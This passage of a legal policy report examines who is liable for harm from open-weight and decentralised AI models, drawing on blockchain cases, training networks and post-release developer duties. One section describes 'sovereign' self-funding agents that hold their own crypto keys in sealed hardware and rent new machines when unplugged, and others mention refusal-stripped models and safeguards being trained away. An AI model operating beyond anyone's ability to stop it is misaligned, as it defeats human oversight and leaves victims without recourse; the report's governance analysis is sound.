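Suppose that in the tenth month the foundation publishes a second version, which the company trained. The company might cite the Stable Diffusion ruling and say that the foundation released this version. An English judgment on copyright and trademarks would help little here, because liability under the Directive depends on who developed the product and who first supplied it commercially. "Making available" includes supplying a product for distribution, so a patient could argue that the company did this when it gave the finished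 weights to the foundation to publish. The company's best answer would be that it donated the weights with no business purpose, which would be hard to believe if it sells a hosted copy of the same version.

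## Who is responsible when no one operates the system?

A foundation has an address, a board and a bank account, so a person injured by its model knows whom to sue. If hundreds of strangers run the model on their own machines, there may be no organisation to sue or to order to stop. Courts have mostly faced this problem with blockchain software, which keeps financial records on many independent computers. Their rulings have depended on who could still change the software, who ran a service around it and who took part in decisions about it.

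### Running a model without an operator

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use "decentralised" only for training on machines that a community provides, with no central coordinator. A project does not qualify if all the machines combine their results through one server, or if one organisation assigns and monitors the work. In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised training method, although some start-ups were aiming for one.

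Slow internet connections were a major obstacle to training one model on machines in different places. The machines must keep combining what they have learned, which normally requires a data centre's very fast cables. Newer methods let each machine work alone for longer and cut this communication by a factor of up to 500. When the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the company's next model, which was trained on a network that anyone could join.

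Running a finished model takes less coordination than training one, because each computer's owner can load a copy of the published weights and answer questions for a fee. Kryś and colleagues point out that serving many users still requires specialised computers, typically in large data centres, where the authorities can intervene. If a network of scattered machines could do the same job, the authorities would have no obvious place to switch it off.

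An AI agent might pay for its own operation. Its creator puts it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The agent generates the secret keys to its cryptocurrency wallet there, so nobody else can spend its money. It earns money by trading or selling analysis and spends it on computing power and storage. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls such agents "sovereign" and argues that responsibility for them is spread across model providers, chip makers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can stop them. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites Spore.fun, an experiment that ran agents of this kind on live networks. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, more cautiously call self-supporting agents a near-term possibility.

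An agent that no one operates can still sometimes be stopped. The owner of the machine it runs on can always unplug that machine, although the agent may have rented another one elsewhere. When deciding who is responsible, a court would probably start with the person who chose the model, wrote the agent's first instructions and supplied its first funds.

### Who can still stop two working networks?

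In 2026 the company Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, mostly on other people's consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software cut the model into seven stages and gave each machine only one. Separate computers, which held no weights, passed text through the stages in order and sent corrections back. Outsiders contributed 330 machines over 40 days. Training continued as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

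Avraham and colleagues emphasise that no single party ever held the complete model. Yet Pluralis could have ended the run at any time. Every machine joined through its gatekeeper program, and only its own computers ran the model's first and last stages and averaged the results within each stage. It also regularly saved copies of the stages to cloud storage, so it could probably have assembled the whole model. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and say their goal is a network without central coordination.

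They also want to make the weights impossible to extract from any machine, so that the contributors keep the model's commercial value. After an injury, outside experts could not test such a model the way they can test published weights, because it would exist only in sealed pieces.

Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, came from a more open network. Participants trained it through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in its own token for AI work. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone could take part, but that the project expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which few hobbyists can afford. Each participant trained a full copy of the model for a while, then uploaded a compressed record of the changes. A program called a validator tested whether those changes improved the model and chose which to use.

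Covenant-72B scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the health fine-tune, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8×10²³ operations, roughly a thirteenth of what the company in the invented case used and a twentieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The company Covenant AI did the final fine-tuning itself and published the weights under an Apache licence, so the model has an identifiable developer no matter how many strangers helped.

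The network itself also has people in charge. Bittensor's *Governance* states that three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control software upgrades and other privileged changes, and that token holders have no vote on the blockchain. A planned system would let up to 32 large stakeholders block changes that the three keyholders have approved, but it was not in place by mid-2026. In July 2024, after thieves stole about $8 million of tokens, the foundation halted transactions on the network.

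Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reported that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the three keyholders and cutting off payments to Covenant's projects. Steeves denied that he could suspend those payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Whichever of them is right, a court could easily find someone with power over the network.

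### Token holders as partners

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs automatically when somebody sends it a transaction. Some projects give decisions about their smart contracts to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote with tokens that anyone can buy.

In August 2021, the company behind bZx, a program for trading with borrowed money, transferred control of it to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), later called Ooki. The company had never registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading in the United States. The CFTC alleged that one aim of the transfer was to make the business "enforcement-proof". The company and its founders settled for $250,000, and the CFTC sued the DAO, which never appeared in court.

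In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* (2023), a federal court in California entered a default judgment ordering the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* explains that the court accepted the CFTC's description of the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that others can sue under its common name. The token holders' power to run and change the software by voting made them such a group. The ruling is weak authority because no defendant contested it, but it is the closest precedent for a developer that gives up control to escape the law.

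Some users of the same software had already sued for negligence after a hacker tricked one of its developers and stole about $55 million. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), another federal court in California let that claim proceed and ruled that the token holders could be members of a general partnership. If they are, each can be personally liable for all of the partnership's debts.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) tested the same idea on large investors. Lido pools people's cryptocurrency to earn rewards. Andrew Samuels lost money on Lido's tokens and sued the DAO and four investment firms that held them, saying Lido should have registered the tokens as securities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) reports that a company appearing on Lido's side argued that Lido was "just autonomous software that runs without human management". But according to Dynamis' *Samuels v. Lido DAO*,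 Lido had more than 70 employees.

The judge let the case proceed against Lido and three of the firms. The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* quotes his reasoning that people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership even if they do not intend to. Miles Jennings, a lawyer at the crypto arm of one of the firms, objected that just posting in a DAO's forum might now make someone liable. That reading seems too broad, because the judge dismissed the claims against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, which Samuels had not accused of actively taking part in management. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses that the judge ruled only on a motion to dismiss, so Samuels still had to prove his allegations.

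### Code that nobody can change

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mix many people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up their power to change the main contracts. Two years later the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued the Treasury.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the users. The sanctions law let the Treasury block "property", and the court ruled that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them, control them or exclude others from them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

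This is the decision that best supports the claim that giving up control ends responsibility, but it depended on the meaning of one word in a sanctions statute. The court did not consider whether the developers were wrong to make contracts that nobody could stop.

Prosecutors in New York charged Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, and in August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. According to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*, the defence says that Storm wrote lawful software that never held customers' money, while the prosecution says that he profited from laundering. Prosecutors also relied on the parts of the service that the founders still ran, such as the website where customers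 used the contracts. Before the trial, Judge Katherine Polk Failla had rejected the argument that a money transmitter must control its customers' funds.

The conviction carries up to five years in prison. Storm has asked the judge to acquit him, but she had not ruled when she postponed the retrial on the other two charges to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). If the conviction stands, a developer can be found guilty over a service built on code he cannot change.

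### Developers and their users' losses

Uniswap lets people trade tokens through smart contracts, and anyone can offer a new token on it. Nessa Risley and others bought tokens there that turned out to be scams. They could not identify the scammers, so in *Risley v. Universal Navigation* (2023) they sued the company that had developed Uniswap, along with its founder and investors.

Judge Failla dismissed the case, comparing it to suing the developer of a self-driving car because somebody had used the car to rob a bank. Uniswap's own contracts had worked as intended, and the scammers had written the code for the fraudulent tokens. In February 2025, an appeals court upheld her decision on the federal securities claims but sent the state-law claims back to her, and she dismissed those in March 2026. The company had some power, since it ran a popular website for trading on Uniswap, but the outcome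 depended on who had written the harmful code.

English judges came close to deciding whether developers who can change code have a duty to do so. Tulip Trading, computer scientist Craig Wright's company, said that hackers had taken its keys to bitcoin worth billions of dollars. It sued a group of Bitcoin developers to make them write a software change that would restore its access. The High Court refused to let the claim go ahead. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Tulip Trading v. van der Laan* (2023), because developers who alone decide on changes to a network might owe duties to the people whose property depends on it.

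The developers replied that they were a shifting group of volunteers and that the machine owners could refuse a change. The Court of Appeal thought only a trial could settle how much power the developers really had, but the trial never took place. In 2024 the High Court found in a separate case that Wright had forged documents to support his claim to have invented Bitcoin, and Tulip dropped its case against the developers, which left the question open in English law.

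### When is a network decentralised enough?

Legislators have tried to write down how little control a network's makers must have before certain rules stop applying to them.

| Rule | Test | Effect of passing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on crypto-assets, recital 22 | The service is fully decentralised, with no intermediary | The regulation does not apply | In force |
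| FIT21 (US House, 2024) | For a year, nobody could alter the system alone, and no issuer or affiliate held 20% of the tokens | Lighter regulation of the token | Lapsed after passing the House |
| CLARITY Act (US House, 2025) | No person or group under common control controls the blockchain | The CFTC takes over from the securities regulator | Passed the House; pending in the Senate |
| Developer protections in the Senate's version of the CLARITY Act | The developer cannot move users' funds alone | The developer is not a money transmitter | Pending |
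| Wyoming's law on decentralised non-profit associations (2024) | At least 100 members join for a non-profit purpose | Members are not personally liable just for belonging | In force |

The European test is the least precise, since the regulation never defines "fully decentralised". A service that runs on unchangeable contracts but depends on one company's website would probably fail it. The Wyoming law instead gives token holders a legal body that others can sue, and in return protects the holders' own savings.

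AI developers, like the developers of decentralised networks, may need to repair a dangerous fault after giving up control. The FIT21 bill sensibly let network developers do this without taking on the duties of someone in control. Under the bill, a network lost its decentralised status if its original developer had recently contributed code that materially changed how it worked, but not if the code only corrected errors or security flaws.

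The CLARITY Act has come closest to becoming law. Senate Republicans released a 616-page draft in July 2026 that kept the protection for developers who do not hold customers' money, according to NYDIG's *CLARITY Returns, but Final Clarity Is Still Elusive*. The bill failed a procedural vote in September, as NPR reported in *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) gives the result as 49 to 50 and reported in October that the bill was still awaiting further action.

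Apart from Wyoming's, these rules concern financial regulation. The developer of a network that passes all of their tests could still face a negligence claim from someone the network injured.

### Publishing code and removing the off switch

AI developers who want the blockchain cases to protect them argue that writing and publishing a program is different from operating it. The DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for decentralised finance, warned that Storm's conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others later misuse. American courts have also treated source code as speech, although they let legislators regulate what the code does when it runs. Without some limit on developers' liability, a volunteer who improved one part of a network's software could be liable for everything its users did.

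*Risley* supports this argument when the model works properly and someone else adds the harmful part. It offers less support when the developer's own model recommends the wrong dose, because the fault is then in what the developer wrote and published.

The blockchain cases also mostly involved people who had chosen to trade in cryptocurrency and lost only money. American tort law seldom compensates purely financial losses, and judges may reasonably expect traders to look into the risks. But AI can injure people who never chose to use it, such as a hospital patient whose ventilator fails during a cyberattack that uses AI.

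The other objection concerns the off switch. Tornado Cash's developers deliberately made it unstoppable. Under the usual American test for a defective design, an injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For a decentralised network, the obvious alternative is the same network with a way to pause it.

An off switch has its own dangers, which a court would have to weigh. A thief could steal the key, a government could demand it to silence critics, and the keyholder could use it against rivals, much as Dare accuses Steeves of doing. Supporters of decentralisation see the absence of a switch as the reason to build such a network. Kryś and colleagues accept that spreading AI more widely could prevent a harmful concentration of power.

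But a developer can reduce these dangers without removing the switch. It could divide the key among several independent bodies, allow them to pause the network for only a few days, or limit the power to the first two years, when the developer is still discovering most of the faults. Bittensor's planned veto shows that engineers can already design shared controls. A developer that considered none of these options would struggle to argue that its design was reasonable.

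The injured person must also show that an off switch would have prevented the harm. This is hard if the weights are public, as in an ordinary open-weight release, because the machine owners could start a new network from the same weights within hours. It is easier if the weights exist only inside the network, as Pluralis intends for its future models, because stopping the network would stop the model.

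### A wrong dose from the network

In the network variant of the invented case, what the company owes depends heavily on who built the network.

If strangers built the network from the published weights, the company neither operated it nor decided to build it without an off switch. The patient can still claim that the company released the original model carelessly or should have warned people in the eighth month, but the network's existence does little to strengthen those claims.

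If the company had instead written the network's software and kept a key that can remove a model, it could remove the health version the day it learned of the dangerous advice. If it did nothing, it would be in a similar position to a company hosting the model itself, whatever it had told the public about decentralisation. *Ooki* and *Lido* suggest that a court would look at the same facts if the company had no key but controlled enough votes to decide what the network offered.

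The case is hardest if the company wrote the software and destroyed the key on the day of launch. The company would cite *Van Loon* to argue that nobody controls the network, and it would be right that nobody did in the eighth month. The patient would reply that the company was careless to destroy the key when it could foresee that people would ask a general model about medicines. That argument might succeed for a patient poisoned in the tenth month, if the company would have used the key and the owners would not have just restarted the health version elsewhere. It would fail for a patient poisoned in the fifth month, because nobody yet knew of a reason to switch the model off.

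The machine owners could also be liable. An owner who rents out a computer and cannot see what it is processing looks more like a supplier than a partner, but one who votes on which models the network offers and shares in the fees looks much more like the investors in *Lido*. If a court found a partnership and awarded the patient $6 million, an owner with 1 percent of the votes might have to pay whatever the partnership could not, then try to recover the other partners' shares from strangers who may be anonymous. Even without a partnership, an owner who read the company's warning and kept offering the health version would be responsible for that decision.

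Most patients would not need any of these arguments, because they would have used a deployer's app. The deployer is a known business with customers, and it chose to rely on a network that nobody could correct. It is as liable for the app as if it ran the model on its own servers. The network's structure matters most to people who used the network directly or were harmed by an attacker who used it. If the attacker is anonymous, the developer may be the only person the victims can find.

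## Which duties could a developer carry out after release?

Lawmakers and courts need to know which tasks a developer can still perform once other people have its model, and which of those tasks help. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, published an early list in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a workshop it held with GitHub in April 2024. The list divides fifteen measures among developers, modifiers, hosting sites and firms that build applications. Ten of the measures aim to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it.

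Two later proposals focus on more capable models. Tse and colleagues cover a model's whole life cycle, from its training data to the versions others make of it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) focuses on the decision to release. All three proposals are recommendations, but the AI Act and the state laws already require some of the same tasks.

### Monitoring and flaw reports

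Partnership on AI asks developers to watch the forums and social media where people discuss their models, much as the European code of practice does. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) shows that outsiders can learn a lot from public pages alone. It traces models altered to remove refusals and counts how often other people repackage them in compressed formats. One account, huihui-ai, had published 192 such models, which others had turned into roughly 1,800 compressed versions. A developer could search for descendants of its own model in a similar way.

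The search would miss private copies, and it wouldn't show whether the versions it found were dangerous. Casper and colleagues regard testing thousands of models as an unsolved problem because there are so many, their designs vary and computing is expensive. A developer would have to choose which versions to test, perhaps the most downloaded ones and those meant for risky uses such as medicine. With that approach, the company in the invented case might have found the health version's mistakes well before the eighth month.

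Users notice faults that no search of public pages would reveal. Partnership on AI proposes secure channels through which outsiders and employees can report incidents, and suggests sharing anonymised data with collections such as the AI Incident Database. The developer needs a contact address, someone to read the reports and a rule about who investigates them. But a channel works only if people know about it and are willing to use it. A patient may not know which model an app contains, so most of the useful reports will probably come from deployers and researchers.

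Publishing the reports is riskier. Drupal announces a security flaw together with a fix, but many copies of a published model will never change, so a detailed account of how to extract dangerous knowledge from it could help attackers for years. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers may leave such details out of public documents, especially if auditors and security organisations can see them. Developers have no similar reason to withhold reports that a model gives wrong doses of medicine, because that information helps patients far more than it helps attackers.

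### Warnings and corrected versions

A developer must find modifiers before it can warn them. Tse and colleagues describe research that maps public repositories into a searchable atlas of related models. A simpler source would be the model card, the page that describes a model on a hosting site. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. All but two had a card, but the cards rarely included a standard description of how earlier models had shaped the new one. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that would include a model's ancestry. If modifiers filled it in honestly, a developer could find most public descendants of its model with a search.

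The people who repackage models are also worth warning. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, they turn each altered model into 2.4 compressed versions on average. If ordinary models spread similarly, a few busy accounts supply many of the copies that apps use, and warning those accounts could reach more users than warning only the person who altered the model.

Corrected versions are less certain to help, because nobody has to adopt them. The research on repackaging found that application developers respond more strongly to compressed, ready-to-run versions than to the number of uploads, so a correction released only at full size may reach few apps. The AI developer can publish compressed versions itself on the same day, which may increase adoption.

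To correct a released system, a developer also needs computing power and staff, which it may no longer have if it has abandoned the project. It can issue a warning without either, as soon as it understands the danger.

### Withdrawing official copies

A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it completely. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

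Partnership on AI recommends that developers and hosting sites decide in advance when they would stop offering a model. For an open model, withdrawal affects only the official download. Other copies are in separate accounts and different formats across several sites, chiefly Hugging Face and Ollama, and no single company controls them all.

Withdrawal still prevents some harm, because newcomers may trust a model they find on its developer's page. But a developer that deletes the page also loses the best place for a warning. Outside experts also need the original files to find out whether a fault came from the developer or the modifier. A sensible developer would therefore replace the public download with an explanation and give these experts the files on request.

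### Enforcing the licence

Partnership on AI suggests a licence that prohibits harmful uses, which developers might require users to accept before downloading the model. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built an AI model for military use on Llama. Özcan and colleagues treat the alleged breach as proof that licence terms give little practical security once the weights are public.

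The case shows that a licence cannot stop a determined user abroad, but licences are unusually hard to enforce against researchers on a Chinese military project, who have little reason to fear an American lawsuit. A company that sells apps in California or Germany has customers and assets to lose, so it may well obey a letter from the developer's lawyers.

The developer often has no relevant term to enforce. Chae and colleagues found that only 21.2 percent of the 500 models referred to an acceptable use policy, while 61.4 percent had permissive licences that leave little or no room for one. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache licence, for example, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that a government can run it on isolated computers with "no usage policy to negotiate". However, restrictions may be becoming more common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which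 counts downloads rather than models, finds that licences with use policies are replacing those that allow any use.

Chae and colleagues also identify legal obstacles. American courts are sceptical of terms that users could have read only by following a link. A permissive licence may override a separate policy that contradicts it. Copyright requires a human author, so it may not protect weights at all, in which case a copyright licence would give the developer little to enforce.

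Licence terms also get lost as models are redistributed. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that only 3.2 percent included both the licence text and a copyright notice. Somebody who downloads one of the others may never see the terms. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) recommends that anyone who needs later users to comply add a contract or restrict access.

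Registration before download would serve both purposes and give the developer a list of people to warn. That list may be its greatest benefit, since a warning can help even when a lawsuit would fail. But strict terms may drive users to less restrictive models, and Partnership on AI fears that this would reduce investment in the safest ones.

### Keeping records

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers document which precautions they considered and why they chose the ones they did. Partnership on AI asks for records of how the developer and outside experts tested the model, what they found and what the developer did about it. For a published model, the developer should also keep an exact copy of each version, its training records and the contact details of anyone who registered.

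Keeping records is the only task on the list that a developer can complete without anyone else's cooperation. Records don't prevent injuries directly, but most of the other tasks depend on them. In the medication case, the company needs the original model and its test results to tell whether its own training caused the wrong doses, and it needs registered users' addresses to write to them.

A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to keep as few records as possible, which is an argument for making record-keeping a duty rather than voluntary. Contact details are personal data, so the company should collect only what it needs to send warnings and delete them once the model is no longer used.

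### What hosting sites and modifiers could do

Tse and colleagues argue that once the developer no longer controls access, hosting sites and deployers have to take over checks on customers and on use. Hosting sites can act faster than a court and against more copies than the developer can. Partnership on AI wants them to provide structured complaint forms and to respond to users who break the rules by warning them, suspending their accounts or making their models harder to find. If a site also runs models for its users, it should monitor that use directly, as an application developer would.

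A site that hosts models can identify the people who upload them, because they have to log in, but it often has much less information about the people who download them. Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. A digital fingerprint of a dangerous file does not match a compressed copy of the same model, so to find such copies a site would need the less reliable tools that detect which model another was derived from.

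Partnership on AI also considers having sites review a model's documents before accepting the model. It warns that reviews could slow down developers who publish frequent revisions, and could make sites look like publishers rather than neutral platforms. Sites could reasonably compromise by reviewing models for medicine and other dangerous uses first, and relying on complaints for the rest.

Modifiers should test their own versions, because they alone know what they changed and what the new version is for. Partnership on AI assigns both modifiers and application developers safety measures for their particular use. In the medication case, the modifier should have checked doses before posting the health version. A hobbyist may lack the money for a medical study, but could at least state that nobody had tested the model on patients. The deployers, who earn money from the app, could pay for proper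 tests.

### Acting before release

Özcan and colleagues argue that because measures taken after release are weak, a developer's main duty must come before release. They conclude that a developer should not release a model it cannot release safely. The best-documented example of a pre-release check is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In both areas, these versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" danger threshold. They might have enabled people to do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models did, but they did not substantially advance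 what people could do. According to OpenAI's *gpt oss model card*, the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in either area, even after this training.

Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge in biology. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. The small gaps support OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. They also mean that several downloadable models were already close to expert level on this test.

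When every developer judges a release by comparing it with existing models, each release may add only a little danger but also raise the baseline for the next one. Tse and colleagues warn that these small increases can add up to a large one, and recommend that developers periodically review the total.

OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the test methods but not the merits of releasing the weights. That is still more scrutiny than most open models receive. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release.

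Even excellent tests can miss a danger. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Tests also cover only the risks they were designed to detect. The gpt-oss testing covered biological threats and cyberattacks, so a model could pass and still recommend a fatal dose of a common medicine. A developer that expects medical use would have to test the model's medical advice separately.

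Staged release, which Z.AI used for GLM-5.3, can reveal uses that testing missed while the developer can still change its plans. For the most dangerous models, Özcan and colleagues would let only verified researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. This approach costs money, and Partnership on AI warns that the weights may leak even from a small group.

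If the company in the medication case had first let outsiders fine-tune the model on its own servers, it might have seen somebody building a health adviser and checked the doses before publishing the model. But a short trial might have ended before anybody thought of building one.

Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to keep a developer's precautions in place after release, but so far others can train them away. Casper and colleagues report that independent testers usually defeat these defences with far less effort than the inventors claimed, and that the more resistant ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Enough retraining can remove any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removal harder.

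Filtering the training data lasts longer. In one project it took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering works best for removing whole fields of knowledge, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens. It does much less to make a model refuse harmful requests, and it may not suit cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need mostly the same knowledge. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's attempt to use it on gpt-oss was ineffective.

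### Could restricting access make people less safe?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restrictions may move dangerous uses somewhere less visible without reducing them. Most countries cannot train a leading model. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips AI needs. For the rest, downloading a model is one of the few ways to have AI that a foreign company cannot switch off. Gomes expects that if they lose that option and get nothing in return, some users will turn to informal channels and others to suppliers outside Western regulation.

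The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, and to a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade bans on things they want, but not how many would find an equally capable substitute if one developer kept one model private. That number depends on what else is available, so the argument is strongest for an ordinary model with many rivals and weakest for a model with abilities that no other open model has.

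Gomes would prefer controls built into AI chips, which could record large training runs and confirm that the machines follow agreed rules. With such chips, weights could circulate while someone still checked how people ran them. But the full technology is not yet available, it would need the cooperation of very few manufacturers, and older chips would stay in use for years, so it offers little help to a developer deciding about a release today.

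Gomes's objection is also limited to restrictions that leave people without a supervised alternative. Gomes supports safety tests and staged deployment before release, so the objection doesn't apply to a developer that tests its model, offers it through its own service for a few months and then publishes the weights. A developer that permanently withholds a dangerous model could answer much of the objection by giving hospitals and universities in poorer countries cheap access to a hosted version.

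### Which duties matter most

The table ranks the seven duties by how much harm they are likely to prevent relative to the effort they take. The order is a judgement, because nobody has compared all seven in practice.

| Rank | Duty | Feasibility | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warn known modifiers, deployers and hosting sites | High, if the developer has kept contact details | High for accidents, because most businesses will want to avoid injuring customers |
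| 2 | Receive flaw reports and publish the safe parts | High | High for faults that users notice |
| 3 | Preserve records | Very high | Indirect, but the other duties depend on it |
| 4 | Issue corrected versions | Medium; needs staff and computing power | Medium; depends on who adopts them |
| 5 | Monitor public use | Medium; the developer cannot test every version | Medium; finds popular versions but not private ones |
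| 6 | Withdraw official copies | Very high | Low to medium; mainly protects newcomers |
| 7 | Enforce the licence | Low | Low, except against businesses that the developer can identify and sue |

The ranking assumes that most people who hold a copy would rather not hurt anyone. None of the seven duties does much to stop an attacker who already has the weights, though monitoring might reveal a new method of attack in time for defenders to prepare.

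In the medication case, the company should save the original model and its test results on the day it learns of the wrong doses. It should then send its warnings without waiting to find out whose training was at fault. Next, it should run the same questions through both versions. If the original also gives dangerous answers, the company should stop offering it and start work on a corrected version. If only the health version does, withdrawing the original would achieve little, and the company's time would be better spent asking the hosting site to take down the health version and finding the people who have repackaged it.

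## Who should pay for harm after release?

People may still get hurt even after a company has sent every warning and corrected every file. They bear the cost themselves unless the law requires the developer, the modifier or the deployer to pay.

The Trump administration wants to rely on liability more than new rules to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Eastland (2026) expects the policy to cause conflicts over who pays, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Existing law also has gaps, since the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI agent acting on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor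 at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that nobody might be liable.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, proposed two model bills, which have no legal force unless a state enacts them. One would extend product liability to injuries of any size, and the other would cover only catastrophes.

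### The product liability bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would end the American dispute over whether software is a product by declaring that a frontier model is one and that its developer is the manufacturer. It suggests a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, but it also covers anyone who develops, maintains or controls a frontier model, regardless of the computing power used. A model counts as frontier if it can handle at least two kinds of mental work, such as language and planning, and could cause death or other serious harm when running without meaningful human control. The company in the invented case is below the threshold, but the bill might still apply to it because wrong medical advice can kill. It might also apply to a foundation that maintains the model.

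The developer stops being the manufacturer only if somebody else made a "substantial alteration" that caused the harm. The alteration must materially change the model's capabilities, behavior or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release or at its last update. Routine fine-tuning and changes that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable" do not qualify.

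For published weights, that exclusion removes almost all of the exception. Developers know that publication lets people fine-tune a model, remove its refusals and adapt it for medicine. A developer could argue that the exclusion covers only the specific changes it could have foreseen, which would not include, for example, a technique invented two years later that gave the model a wholly new ability. A court might accept that argument, but not for the health version, since the developer of a general model should expect somebody to build a health adviser. The European Union's rule on modification also depends on foresight, but the test is whether the manufacturer foresaw the change in its own risk assessment, not whether it should have known.

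The reference to the last update gives developers a reason to stop correcting their models. If a developer keeps publishing corrected versions, a court may judge its foresight by a later date, when people know more about what modifiers do, whereas a developer that abandons its model would still be judged by the original date.

The developer must also prove that a substantial alteration probably occurred and probably caused the harm. If the altered version is public, experts can compare it with the original, as Hacker and Holweg suggest. If an attacker altered a private copy and then deleted it, the developer will probably be unable to prove this, even if the attacker's changes were the main cause of the harm. This rule puts the risk of missing evidence on the developer, who chose to publish the model, though victims must still show which model the attacker used.

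A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider the developer's tests and safeguards, and whether a person could have stopped the model in time. Hosted models do better on several of these factors, including access controls, monitoring of use and safeguards that resist fine-tuning. But the ability to stop a model concerns the people who operate it, and a hospital that runs its own copy can switch it off immediately. A court would also consider whether a developer that might publish its weights tested what happens when someone fine-tunes the safeguards away. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity, which would give it a better defence in those areas than a developer that tested only the finished model.

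The bill would require developers to keep records of tests, incidents and model behavior for at least six years after release. If a developer cannot produce the relevant records, the court may infer that those records would have counted against the developer. This inference is reasonable for missing test results, but not for logs of conversations on strangers' computers, which the developer never had. Six years may also be too short, because the bill sets no date on which liability ends, and a developer could later need records it had lawfully deleted.

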